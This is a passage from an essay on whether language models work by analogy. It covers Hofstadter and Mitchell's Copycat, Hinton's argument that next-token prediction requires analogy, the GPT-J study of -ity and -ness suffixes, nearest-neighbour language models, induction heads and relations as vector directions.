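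Copycat's concepts also have no sharp boundaries. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe a concept as a central node surrounded by a cloud of other concepts that it might slip into, and the cloud thins with distance from the node. The 1984 memo had already described a whole language this way, with words and stock phrases as nuclei surrounded by clouds of associations. A language model also spreads a word's meaning across the many numbers in a vector, and gives related words similar vectors.

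Copycat and language models are most alike in how context determines relevance. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) give the example of Greg, a dinner guest who hasn't arrived. At first his host thinks of traffic or trouble parking. Two hours later the host is phoning the hospital and starting to wonder, "Did I dream I invited him?" Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that every concept should have some probability of becoming relevant in every situation, but that these probabilities should differ enormously and change with the context. The softmax likewise gives every token in the vocabulary some chance of coming next, since exp(z) is never zero, and the text so far makes most of those chances tiny. Attention heads do something similar inside the network, because how much one word's vector influences another depends on the contents of both.

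I don't think any of this is strong evidence of foresight, because a system could adjust all its associations to suit each new text and still complete patterns only by surface similarity. Sensitivity to context makes slippage possible, but a model also has to slip the right concepts together, as Copycat did when it reversed xyz.

### Every word as one side of an analogy

Hofstadter's 2001 essay *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, the source of the chair and snow shadow examples, extends the theory from letter strings to ordinary speech. Hofstadter argues that whenever people use a word, they make an analogy in real time between the present situation and the earlier ones that gave the word its meaning. He applies this to "probably" and "Whatever!" as much as to nouns.

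The essay's evidence includes how people choose between similar expressions. When an acquaintance approaches him in a corridor in Italy, Hofstadter has a second or two to choose between *buon giorno*, *salve* and *ciao*. He describes the choice as a "vote" among his neurons, with dozens or hundreds of unconscious factors each contributing a little. Sometimes a speaker blends two candidates, saying "easy-go-lucky" when both "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky" come to mind.

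This closely resembles the way a language model scores every possible next token using many small contributions. The examples are good evidence for Hofstadter's claim that words compete, but they are not evidence that each word's support comes from an analogy, since surface associations could produce the same hesitations and blends.

One anecdote in the essay fits Gentner's stricter definition. Hofstadter was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word and had the clever idea of starting with a silent k, as in "kn". As he realized that this probably wouldn't work, he suddenly remembered waiting for a friend in a Danish fishing village about fifteen years earlier. Instead of walking around the streets, he had stood at the far end of a long pier, hoping the friend would spot him there. The two situations share almost nothing except an attractive but unlikely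 plan that is starting to fail. Such remindings clearly happen, though Trench and Minervino's film experiment suggests that people recall past cases much more readily when surface details match too.

Hofstadter bases a general account of thought, which he calls the "central cognitive loop", on remindings like this one. A person brings a memory from long-term into short-term memory and unpacks some of its contents. Perceiving those contents triggers further memories by analogy, and the process repeats. Copycat models the perception but has no large store of memories, so it implements only part of the loop. A language model also generates text in a loop, with each new token becoming part of the input for the next. Its weights could be compared to long-term memory and the text so far to short-term memory, but it is disputed whether the process connecting them is analogy.

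The essay also rejects the phrase "analogical reasoning". Hofstadter considers analogy central to thought, and reasoning and problem-solving peripheral to it. If he is right, finding that language models work by analogy would be stronger evidence that they think than that they reason.

### Can a neural network slip?

Hofstadter and Mitchell placed Copycat between traditional symbolic programs and connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models. They argued that such networks had no counterpart to slippage. A slippage is a discrete jump from one concept to another, so each concept needs a definite core. Localist networks, which use one node per concept, have cores but no clouds around them. Distributed networks represent a concept as a pattern across many nodes, which gives it something like a cloud but no core.

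They accepted that a region without a core could still support discrete jumps if it had an explicit name, and this exception turned out to be important. Language models read and write names all the time. If a model solving the xyz puzzle writes "successor" for one string and "predecessor" for the other, it has made a discrete change, even if its vectors changed gradually. In a chain of thought, the word it wrote then influences everything after it.

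That removes the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that language models slip concepts. A model might write "predecessor" only because similar explanations in its training data did. Slippage might also occur in the vectors without any corresponding word in the output. Settling this requires experiments on particular models.

Hofstadter and Mitchell's other contrast with neural networks has held up less well. The Slipnet changes shape in response to a puzzle and tends to "snap back" when the context is gone. *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) describes a default setting in which the distances between concepts are neutral. Connectionist networks instead adapt by changing their weights, and the 1995 chapter reports no tendency for the weights to return to an earlier state.

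But the Slipnet's temporary changes should be compared with a language model's vectors, not its weights. When a conversation ends, a trained model keeps its weights and loses its vectors. It therefore snaps back completely, in the sense that every conversation starts from the same state, as every run of Copycat does. This was already possible in 1995, since anyone could stop training a network and then use it.

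The similarity is weaker within a single text. In the Slipnet, an active concept decays unless something keeps it active. A transformer keeps the vectors it has computed for earlier tokens unchanged for as long as those tokens stay in its input, although later positions may attend to them less. So if a conversation moves from a puzzle about reversed alphabets to an ordinary one, we can't tell from the architecture alone whether the reversed reading will stop influencing the answers.

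### Temperature as feedback

Copycat's temperature, like a language model's sampling temperature, controls how random a choice is. Copycat calculates its temperature from the structures it has built. Hofstadter and Mitchell contrasted this with simulated annealing, an optimization technique in which the temperature falls on a fixed schedule. In a 1989 paper, Mitchell and Hofstadter justified the feedback with a problem about a slot machine that has two arms with unknown payout rates. The best strategy is to keep trying both arms but favor the better-looking one exponentially more as evidence comes in. A language model's sampling temperature usually stays at one value and doesn't respond to evidence.

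A language model has a partial substitute in the spread of its scores. After "The square root of 4 is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on a few continuations, so sampling is hardly random even at T = 1. After "My favorite color is", several words are plausible, so chance matters more. The randomness of the output therefore depends on how much the preceding text narrows down what comes next, even though the temperature stays the same.

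This doesn't reproduce Copycat's response to failure. When the temperature jumped to 100 in the xyz run, the program could take apart an interpretation that had seemed nearly perfect. A language model that becomes uncertain can't delete what it has written. It can write that the attempt failed and try something else, which often works, but the failed attempt stays in its input.

Copycat's temperature also measures how good an answer is separately from how often the program produces it, as with mrrjjjj. A token's probability combines the two, since it may be high because the answer fits the problem or because the answer is common in text. McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments show a model failing to separate the two.

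### Choosing notes with weighted dice

One passage in the 1995 chapter reads like an objection to language models. Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that intelligence needs randomness, then imagine a skeptic asking how a melody could have any overall coherence if a program chose each note by throwing dice, "even weighted dice". They agree that it couldn't. Choosing the next note is a top-level decision, and they wanted randomness only in the small exploratory steps that come before one. Language models generate text in almost exactly the way the skeptic describes, with tokens in place of notes.

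The objection depends on where the weights come from. If they came from a table of how often each note follows the previous one, the melody would wander, as text made that way does. A language model instead computes new weights for every token from the entire text so far, so they can reflect that the sentence needs a plural verb or that the story's murderer is left-handed. The coherence comes from these weights. The dice only choose among the options the weights allow, and a modern model still produces coherent text when a user removes the dice by lowering the temperature to nearly zero.

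Luck sometimes decided which overall interpretation Copycat chose. For "abc becomes abd; ssrrqqpp becomes ?", the 1988 paper shows a run in which two interpretations were equally strong. One leads to ssrrqqoo and the other to ttrrqqpp, and the second lost because of "an unlucky throw of the dice". Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote that if the competition is still close after careful exploration, it hardly matters which side wins. The same argument holds for a language model choosing between "big" and "large".

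It works less well over a long text, where small risks add up. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the best token has a probability of 0.99. The chance of choosing it every time is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so most such passages will include at least one other token. Many of these departures, such as a synonym, are harmless, and the model takes each one into account when it computes the next set of weights. But a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation can make the result wrong, so the objection has some force there, even if it fails as a general argument against sampling.

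Language models create a bigger problem for the other half of the argument, the claim that randomness is unavoidable in any parallel, emergent model of mind. Hofstadter and Mitchell reasoned that many processors working at their own speeds act at random relative to one another, so even parallel hardware would not remove the randomness. A transformer is highly parallel, but its parts work in step, one layer after another, and the same text can always produce the same scores. It therefore lacks the randomness they thought essential, though it does have some where they thought it would do harm. A machine evidently doesn't have to explore ideas at random to use language flexibly, though people may explore them that way.

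### Concepts written in by hand

The largest difference is that Copycat didn't learn. It kept nothing from one run to the next and never formed a new permanent concept. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose its concepts, linked them and gave each one a depth based on their own sense of which concepts matter across many kinds of situation. They still argued that the project concerned learning in a looser sense, since the program adapts its concepts to each new context.

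This also separates Copycat from Hofstadter's later theory. According to the 2001 essay, a concept is a package of analogies that a person builds up over a lifetime by combining small concepts into larger ones. Copycat's "successor" is a node with a depth, some links and an activation, and it contains no remembered cases. A language model is closer to the essay's account, since it acquires whatever concepts it has from an enormous number of examples of words in use. The Copycat papers don't suggest that predicting text could be a way to acquire concepts. And learning concepts from examples doesn't mean that a model stores them as analogies, as the exemplar models and rules in the previous section show.

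### Hofstadter's change of mind

Until a few years ago, Hofstadter was a well-known critic of deep learning, including early versions of GPT. When Kim asked him about recent progress in a 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, he described watching his "most core beliefs about the world" collapse. He had always thought machines could in principle match human intelligence, but he had expected it to take hundreds of years. Now he thought they might soon far surpass it, perhaps in five years or in twenty, and he found this terrifying.

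His reasons had to do with meaning. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced sentences by following random paths through a grammar and filling in random words. Some sounded fairly meaningful, but he decided they weren't, because the words didn't track anything in the world. By 2023, he told Kim, systems like ChatGPT were using words so consistently that he had to start treating the words as meaningful. He reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems had gone. He also mentioned their mistakes, such as a supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n = 1, it is 4).

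Each step in that argument is open to question. Someone could agree that a model's words correspond to the world but attribute this to the people who wrote its training data. The argument also starts from what the systems produce, so it gives little insight into how they produce it.

Hofstadter did say he was surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, since he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a system without internal loops. A transformer does compute a single token this way. Over a whole answer, though, there is a loop because the model's output becomes its input, which is a little like working by making notes and rereading them. So his surprise may be partly misplaced, though it's still remarkable how much a loop through written text can do.

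In the interview he never says that language models make analogies, or that they have confirmed or refuted the ideas behind Copycat. He had strong reasons to resist changing his mind about what such systems can do, so his concession is striking, but it doesn't show that they work by analogy.

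## The argument that predicting the next token requires analogy

Hofstadter's claim that people make an analogy every time they use a word is a claim about people. A separate argument reaches much the same conclusion about machines, starting from the prediction task and saying nothing about how any particular network works. Parts of it come up in interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and did much of the early work on neural networks. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, a position paper, comes closest to stating it outright. In steps, it goes like this:

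1. Almost every long context is new, so a predictor cannot look up what followed it before.
2. It must therefore rely on what followed other contexts, which it treats as similar.
3. To predict well, it has to count contexts as similar when their relations and roles match, and not only when their words do.
4. Relying on a similarity of relations is analogy.

If all four premises hold, any good next-token predictor works by analogy.

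### Why a table of past text runs out

Suppose only ten tokens could plausibly follow the context (the text so far) at each point. There would still be 10^20 plausible passages of twenty tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens could contain at most one in ten million of them. Some passages, such as licence terms and famous speeches, do recur word for word, but a question someone has just typed about their landlord almost certainly doesn't.

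When the context is short, though, a table of phrases can predict some tokens. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview, Hinton describes a big table of phrases in which "chips" often follows "fish and". Van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory-based Language Models* that a predictor can get up to about 16% of tokens right in educational web text from the preceding token alone. *The COUNT* (2026) adds a table of what follows short contexts to small language models, which then reach a quality that would otherwise take more computation.

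But a predictor that uses such a table ignores most of the context. It treats a restaurant review and a lecture on marine biology as the same if both have just reached "fish and", which is already a judgment of similarity, though a very crude one. So the first premise is true of long contexts, and looking up short ones is a primitive version of what the second premise describes.

### Rules as another way to handle new text

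The second premise has a gap, because a predictor could also handle new text by following a rule. A network that can add could complete "4,817 + 2,356 =" without ever having processed that sum or a similar one. Copying the answer to a similar sum could even cause an error. For example, the answer to 4,817 + 2,355 is 7,172, which is one too low.

A defender might say that the rule for addition treats all sums as similar, but in that sense the premise is true of every predictor that beats chance on new text, and it no longer supports the conclusion that prediction requires analogy. The defender has a better case about learning. A network presumably learns addition from examples, and it may well find the rule by comparing them. Once it has the rule, however, it can do the next sum without using any of those examples, and the argument was meant to be about what the network does when it predicts.

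Borchmann would consider this difference less important. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, he treats rules as frequent patterns and exceptions as infrequent ones, on a single scale. In one of his examples, Latin had *septendecim* ("seven-ten") for 17 but *duodeviginti* ("two-from-twenty") for 18. Speakers later extended the additive pattern by analogy, and Italian now has *diciotto* ("ten-and-eight"). Somebody learning Italian today could get the same word from a rule. Repeated analogy can therefore produce something that looks exactly like a rule, but we can't tell from this history whether a given speaker or network is using analogy or a rule.

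The second premise still applies, but only where no rule determines the next word. This is the case in much of language. For example, no rule of English requires "chips" to follow "fish and".

### When the same words need different predictions

Borchmann's case for the third premise starts with older language models that counted short sequences of words. Such a model treats "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as unrelated because they share no words. A transformer gives related words similar vectors, so it can generalize from one sentence to the other. According to Borchmann, it can "find and apply the closest learned analogy" when given a new problem.

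A predictor could match the sentences in the example one word at a time, because Anna resembles Lily, "likes" resembles "loves", and cats resemble dogs. The example therefore doesn't need relations. A better test keeps the words and changes the roles. After "The dog chased the cat up the stairs, and the animal in front was the", the next word should be "cat". If "dog" and "cat" swap places, it should be "dog". A predictor has to keep track of who is chasing whom to get both right.

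How much this matters depends on what counts as predicting well. Most tokens can be predicted without a detail like this, so a predictor that ignored roles would still do fairly well on average. But it would fail badly at answering questions, which is the case Hinton usually has in mind. So the third premise is plausible for the kind of prediction that makes a language model useful, though it is hard to say exactly where the requirement begins.

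Keeping track of roles isn't the same as making an analogy, since a program could use a grammatical rule to identify the chaser. Borchmann's paper calls analogy the "core mechanism" of language models, but he argues this from their architecture and reports no experiment on it. The usual example is arithmetic on word vectors. As a reader describes in a comment under Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The vectors contain the relation, but a person does the subtraction, and Borchmann classes the ability as external to the older models that showed it.

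### Which definition of analogy?

The fourth premise seems to depend on how analogy is defined, and definitions differ. In Gentner's sense, an analogy carries relations from one case to another. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of one thing chasing another. If the network has blended them into a general pattern for chasing, there is no particular case left to carry relations from, and the result would count as an abstraction in Gentner's 1983 table. To reach analogy in her sense, the argument needs the further premise that the predictor uses particular cases and not just what it has distilled from them.

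The linguists' definition is easier to satisfy because it requires only a similar old form and a pattern to copy from it. Under that definition, the second premise would nearly be enough on its own, and the third would be unnecessary.

Hinton uses "analogy" more loosely still. In a University of Edinburgh (2024) interview, his example of what he calls analogical reasoning is a choice between two absurd claims, that all cats are male and all dogs are female, or the reverse. Hinton reports that men in his culture find the second obviously more natural, though some women don't. Similarity between vectors can explain this preference, though logic can't, because for these men the features of "cat" overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man". He adds that comparing two vectors is a basic operation in a transformer, whereas the simplest early networks couldn't compute whether two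 inputs were the same.

That is a real advantage of transformers, but the cats and dogs are a poor example of analogy in Gentner's sense. Hinton attributes the choice to overlapping features, which structure mapping discards.

### Compost heaps and atom bombs

Hinton offers a different argument and a better example in Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*. He says that large language models are "looking for common structure" because it lets them encode information more efficiently. He recalls asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions. A network that has learned this can store the shared part once. Hinton thinks that models have done the same for hundreds of pairs that people haven't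 noticed, and that creativity comes from "seeing these analogies between apparently very different things".

This argument depends on the network being too small to store everything separately, not on contexts being new. Hinton told Mounk that the largest models have about a trillion connections but learn from trillions of examples. Human brains, by contrast, have connections to spare, but a person lives for only about two billion seconds. Limited space pushes a network to find what different things share, including things whose descriptions have hardly any words in common. This supports the third premise much better than the Anna and Lily example does.

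It supports the fourth less well. If the network stores "chain reaction" once and connects both heaps and bombs to it, it has an abstraction, which it might apply to each case without ever comparing the two. Either process would produce GPT-4's answer. Hinton also reports no check of whether the training data already contained the comparison, so GPT-4 could have recalled it. And a network can save space in simpler ways, such as storing only that certain words tend to appear together.

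### Does good prediction force understanding?

Hinton argues that when the context is a question and the next token begins the answer, a predictor has to understand the question to do really well. He concludes that training a network to predict forces it to understand.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*. He doesn't dispute Hinton's description of chatbots, but he thinks it gets people wrong, because people often talk usefully without much understanding. When somebody describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds Gelman of something he has thought about before, and he offers that. He finds this "shallow, associative response" often more helpful than attacking the problem directly, which his colleagues have usually tried already. At some point, though, he has to stop and work through the logic, which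 takes a different kind of concentration, and he compares the two to jogging and running.

In the shallow mode Gelman describes, a new problem reminds him of an old one and he carries something over, which is close to analogy. He and Hinton therefore hardly disagree about whether prediction works by analogy, but they do disagree about whether that is enough. Gelman thinks someone can make a lot of progress on a problem this way without understanding it.

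He acknowledges that his evidence is introspection. One commenter pointed out that careful reasoning might feel different from association without being different. Another asked how Hinton knows that understanding is the *only* way to predict well, since ChatGPT would be a counterexample if it predicts well without understanding. That reply assumes ChatGPT doesn't understand, but it does show how much Hinton's argument depends on the word "only".

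Gelman also suspects that Hinton overlooks the difference between associative and logical thinking, but Hinton's interview with Mounk suggests otherwise. In it, Hinton distinguishes deliberate reasoning from intuition, groups analogy and perception with intuition, and says that AI research went wrong by starting with reasoning. He thinks people use reasoning to correct their intuitions and expects models to do the same. The remaining dispute is over whether reasoning can develop from prediction.

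### Two hundred invented adjectives

Arguments from the task can show what a predictor would need, but finding out what a network does takes an experiment. The main direct test concerns the second premise, specifically whether a network relies on similar cases or on rules. In a paper whose final version appeared in PNAS in May 2025, Hofmann and colleagues studied how GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion weights, turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. They picked GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could fit two much simpler models to the same vocabulary and see which one better predicted GPT-J's choices.

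One of the simple models learns rules by comparing pairs such as an adjective and its noun. It builds increasingly general rules from what the pairs share, scores each rule by how reliably it works, and applies the most reliable matching rule to a new adjective. The other, the exemplar model, compares the new adjective with stored words and gives more weight to those that are more similar. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each model both to types, counting each distinct word once, and to tokens in the linguists' sense, counting every occurrence.

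For the test they generated 50 invented adjectives in each of four classes, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile. They measured to which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability for each adjective, using 12 prompts. Some prompts asked for a noun, while others gave just the adjective and an arrow. The table shows the share of GPT-J's choices that each simple model matched.

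| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The first two rows are ties because these classes are regular. Every simple model always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, and GPT-J nearly always did too. (Its only lapses with -ish were "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both with the same prompt.)

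The other two classes, -ive and -ous, vary between -ity and -ness, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness". The exemplar model that counts tokens does best on both classes. For -ous, its lead over both rule models is statistically significant. For -ive, its lead is significant over the rule model that counts types but not over the one that counts tokens.

These leads are small. With 50 words in a class, the difference between 0.703 and 0.657 is about two words, and the winning model still gets about three choices in ten wrong, where guessing would get five wrong. The exemplar model that counts types came last in both variable classes, behind both rule models, so the results favor exemplars over rules only when the exemplars are weighted by how often they occur.

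The made-up adjective "pepulative" shows why it matters to combine exemplars with token counts. GPT-J chose the suffix -ness, and so does the exemplar model when it counts tokens. When it counts types, the exemplar model gives -ity. Both rule models also chose -ity, because they applied a rule that -ity follows -tive.

### Frequency and regular words

Invented words can't show whether GPT-J uses rules or exemplars for the regular classes, so Hofmann and colleagues tested real words. They took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured how much more probability GPT-J gave that noun than the one that doesn't occur. Then they compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If GPT-J formed nouns from -ish adjectives by rule, they reasoned, the gap in probability should be the same for both groups.

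GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones in all ten classes of adjective tested, with every prompt. The difference was smallest in the most regular classes and largest where similar adjectives take different endings. An exemplar model predicts this pattern because remembering the word itself adds little when all similar adjectives take -ness, but can determine the ending when they are split. Across nearly 49,000 real adjectives, GPT-J also gave a higher probability to the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time.

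Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of these classes. I think this goes too far, because a network that had a rule and also remembered common words would also predict common words with more confidence. The pattern across classes is harder to explain this way, and it is good evidence that remembered words and their neighbors both contribute. It is still unclear whether GPT-J uses a rule for new words in -ish, where a rule would be most likely to operate.

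### People count words differently

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counts types did best, matching the majority choice for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous adjectives. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%. People seem to rely on how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J gives extra weight to frequent words.

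A second comparison supports the same conclusion. People tend to find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognize its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those that divide into familiar parts as more familiar than those that don't, but GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency.

The University of Oxford's press release about the study is titled *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*. The resemblance is that both people and GPT-J appear to generalize from stored examples. However, GPT-J's choices were less like the human participants' than those of any of the four simple models. Janet Pierrehumbert, the senior author, says in the release that language models "do not think as abstractly as humans do".

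GPT-4, the only newer model in the study, matched people even less often, at 44% for -ive and 40% for -ous, both below chance. The comparison with GPT-J isn't quite fair, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities and Hofmann and colleagues had to prompt GPT-4 to choose a noun instead. Its training data is also private, so they couldn't fit the simple models to the text it was trained on. Still, the versions that counted tokens again fitted better than those that counted types, so GPT-J's behavior doesn't seem peculiar to one small model. Extending the finding to the models of 2026 without testing them would be rash.

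The study also covers only the choice between -ity and -ness, a part of English where similarity of form is an unusually good guide, and the exemplar model has no access to meaning. The study supports the second premise for word formation in GPT-J but gives no evidence on the third, since neither GPT-J nor the simple models had to match relations between dissimilar things.

### Predictors built on similarity

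Another way to examine the argument is to build a predictor that can work only by similarity and measure how well it predicts, as van den Bosch and colleagues did with a system called Olifant. Olifant has no neural network. Its most faithful version stores every four-token context in its training text, along with the token that followed. Given a new context, it finds the nearest stored ones and predicts from the tokens that followed them. Each mismatched position adds to the distance, and positions closer to the token being predicted count for more.

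Olifant keeps improving as its memory grows. A line fitted to all the results for one of its faster versions shows accuracy rising by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training text. If that trend continued, this version would predict about 39% of tokens correctly with a trillion tokens of training text. The largest training set had five billion. Accuracy seemed to rise faster above one billion tokens, by about 7 points per tenfold increase, but that estimate is based on five measurements.

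*Eco-friendly LLMs*, a master's thesis, found that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early families of transformers, were more accurate than the same memory-based methods. *WOPR*, the project page of a related system, reports that the system performs worse than current transformers and lists the lack of an attention mechanism among its drawbacks. These systems are also limited in what they can count as similar. Olifant's distance measure only registers whether two tokens are identical, so "cats" is as far from "dogs" as it is from "although", and Borchmann's complaint about Anna and Lily fully applies.

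An earlier design gets around this by taking its measure of similarity from a neural network. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, started with a trained transformer and ran it over its own training text. For every position, they stored the vector the network computed for the context, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and lets them vote, with closer ones counting for more. This is the exemplar formula again, with contexts in place of words. The system then mixes the vote with the network's ordinary prediction:

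p(y | x) = λ · p_neighbors(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_network(y | x)

The setting λ is the weight given to the neighbors. On Wikipedia text, the best value was 0.25. If the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the neighbors give it 0.80, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.53.

Adding the neighbors lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the network had already trained on all the stored examples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network on only 100 million tokens and let it look up neighbors among 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion.

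This is good evidence that similarity is a powerful basis for prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that networks are better at recognizing which contexts are alike than at predicting what follows them. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be continued in the same way, without knowing the title of any of his novels.

The type of similarity made a large difference. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the neighbors with a model that counted short word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. In one example, several retrieved contexts shared the phrase "impact on the" with the new context, but the system put almost all the weight on the most relevant one. So the network's vectors capture something about contexts that matching words doesn't. That fits the third premise, though what they capture could just as easily be topic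 or meaning as relations.

The same results count against the simple picture that transformers are nearest-neighbor machines. If the network were already looking up its training examples this way, adding a separate lookup should have helped little. The neighbors helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-duplicates of training sentences, which suggests that the network's own memory for individual cases is patchy. Hinton's argument about space would predict this. According to *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021), storing the contexts from 100 million tokens could take 200 gigabytes. The network in the 2019 experiments had 247 million weights, which would fit in about half a gigabyte at the same precision.

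Researchers still use the method. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), for example, includes a store of this kind, built from Wikipedia, in its experiments. The method is attractive as a model of analogy mainly because anyone can list the remembered cases behind a prediction. But a transformer determines the distances between those cases, and the list doesn't show why the transformer placed two contexts close together.

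## What happens inside a model when it completes a pattern

A transformer's vectors place similar contexts close together, but that doesn't show what the network does with the similarity. Researchers study this in two ways. They can record the vectors and check what information they contain, often by training a small classifier (a probe) to extract it. This evidence is correlational, since a vector can contain information that the network never uses. Researchers can also intervene while the network runs. In activation patching, they save a component's output on one text, insert it into the run on another text, and see whether the prediction changes. In ablation, they remove a component, for example by replacing its output with an average. Interventions give better evidence about mechanism, but only for the models and tasks researchers have tested.

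### Attention as a weighted average

To move information between positions in a text, an attention head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query q at the current position with the key k_j at every position so far, and averages the values v_j:

w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

output = Σ_j w_j v_j

The dot product q · k_j is a number that grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions, and d is the number of entries in each vector. If three positions have scores (dot products divided by √d) of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value.

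Statisticians have used averages of this kind since the 1960s under the name of kernel smoothing. To estimate the price of a house, a kernel smoother averages the prices of known houses and gives more weight to those of similar size. Attention is an exact case of this when all the keys have the same length, because

|q − k_j|² = |q|² + |k_j|² − 2 q · k_j

The first two terms on the right are then the same for every position, so the weight is proportional to exp(−|q − k_j|² / 2√d). This is nearly the psychologists' exemplar formula, with squared distance in place of distance.

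The attention formula also describes retrieval in modern Hopfield networks, which are models of memory that store patterns and restore the right one from a damaged copy. One step of retrieval replaces the damaged copy with a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns, using each pattern's dot product with the copy as its score. This is attention with the stored patterns as both keys and values. The network retrieves a pattern almost exactly if it matches far better than the rest, but produces a blend if several match about equally well.

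A single head can therefore complete patterns by similarity. But it compares positions in the current text, not examples from training, which affect the result only through the weights. Queries and keys also come from different learned transformations, so two words can score highly without resembling each other. For example, a verb's query can match the key of its object. A head in the first layer also can't find what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, because a word's key there contains no information about its neighbors.

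### Induction heads

Two layers are enough to solve this problem. Elhage and colleagues described the solution in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues studied it further in 2022. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the word "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word has occurred once, and the text has now reached a second "w".

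1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies in information about the token before it. The vector at "ax" now also records that "w" came first.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "w" computes a query that matches the key of any position that comes after a "w". Most of the weight falls on "ax".
3. The head copies the value from that position, which raises the score of "ax" as the next token.

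The network has completed "A B … A" with "B". This works whatever tokens A and B are, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so the network is copying B from the current text rather than recalling the pair from training. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning.

An induction head fails when the text doesn't repeat itself exactly. If a French list includes "pommes de terre" and the English translation has reached "pot", there is no earlier "pot" to copy "atoes" from.

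### Copying a meaning

Feucht and colleagues found heads that can help with the potatoes. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, four open models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights each. They reasoned that a head carrying the whole word "waxwing" should make "ax" more likely even if it acted one position before the "w". So they took each head's output at that earlier position in a text that had contained the word, patched it into a text that hadn't, and measured the probability of "ax" two tokens ahead.

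The highest-scoring heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, were mostly different from the heads that copy single tokens. The concept induction heads attended to the end of the earlier word, where models tend to gather its meaning. Some heads also raised the probability of random tokens two steps ahead, but the largest of these effects were at least three times smaller.

Feucht and colleagues tested the two types of head by removing each in turn, a method called ablation. Each test gave a model a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list. Without its token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Without its concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but still copied well. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, presumably because either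 type of head can do this alone. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing the token-copying heads from Pythia gave less clear results.

With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, writing "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can understand written words without access to their sound or spelling. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

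These interventions show that the models can match words by meaning even when the words share no tokens. That is completion by similarity, but with a much better measure of similarity than Olifant's exact matching of tokens. The antonym result shows that a model needs these heads to get from "hot" to "cold", but the heads may supply only the meaning of "hot", in which case something else has to supply the relation "opposite of".

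### Relations as directions

One proposal is that a relation is a direction in the space of word vectors. In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson suggested that people solve "A is to B as C is to ?" by going from C in the same direction, and by the same distance, as from A to B:

D ≈ C + (B − A)

The four points form a parallelogram. If A is "man", B is "king" and C is "woman", then B − A + C leads to "queen".

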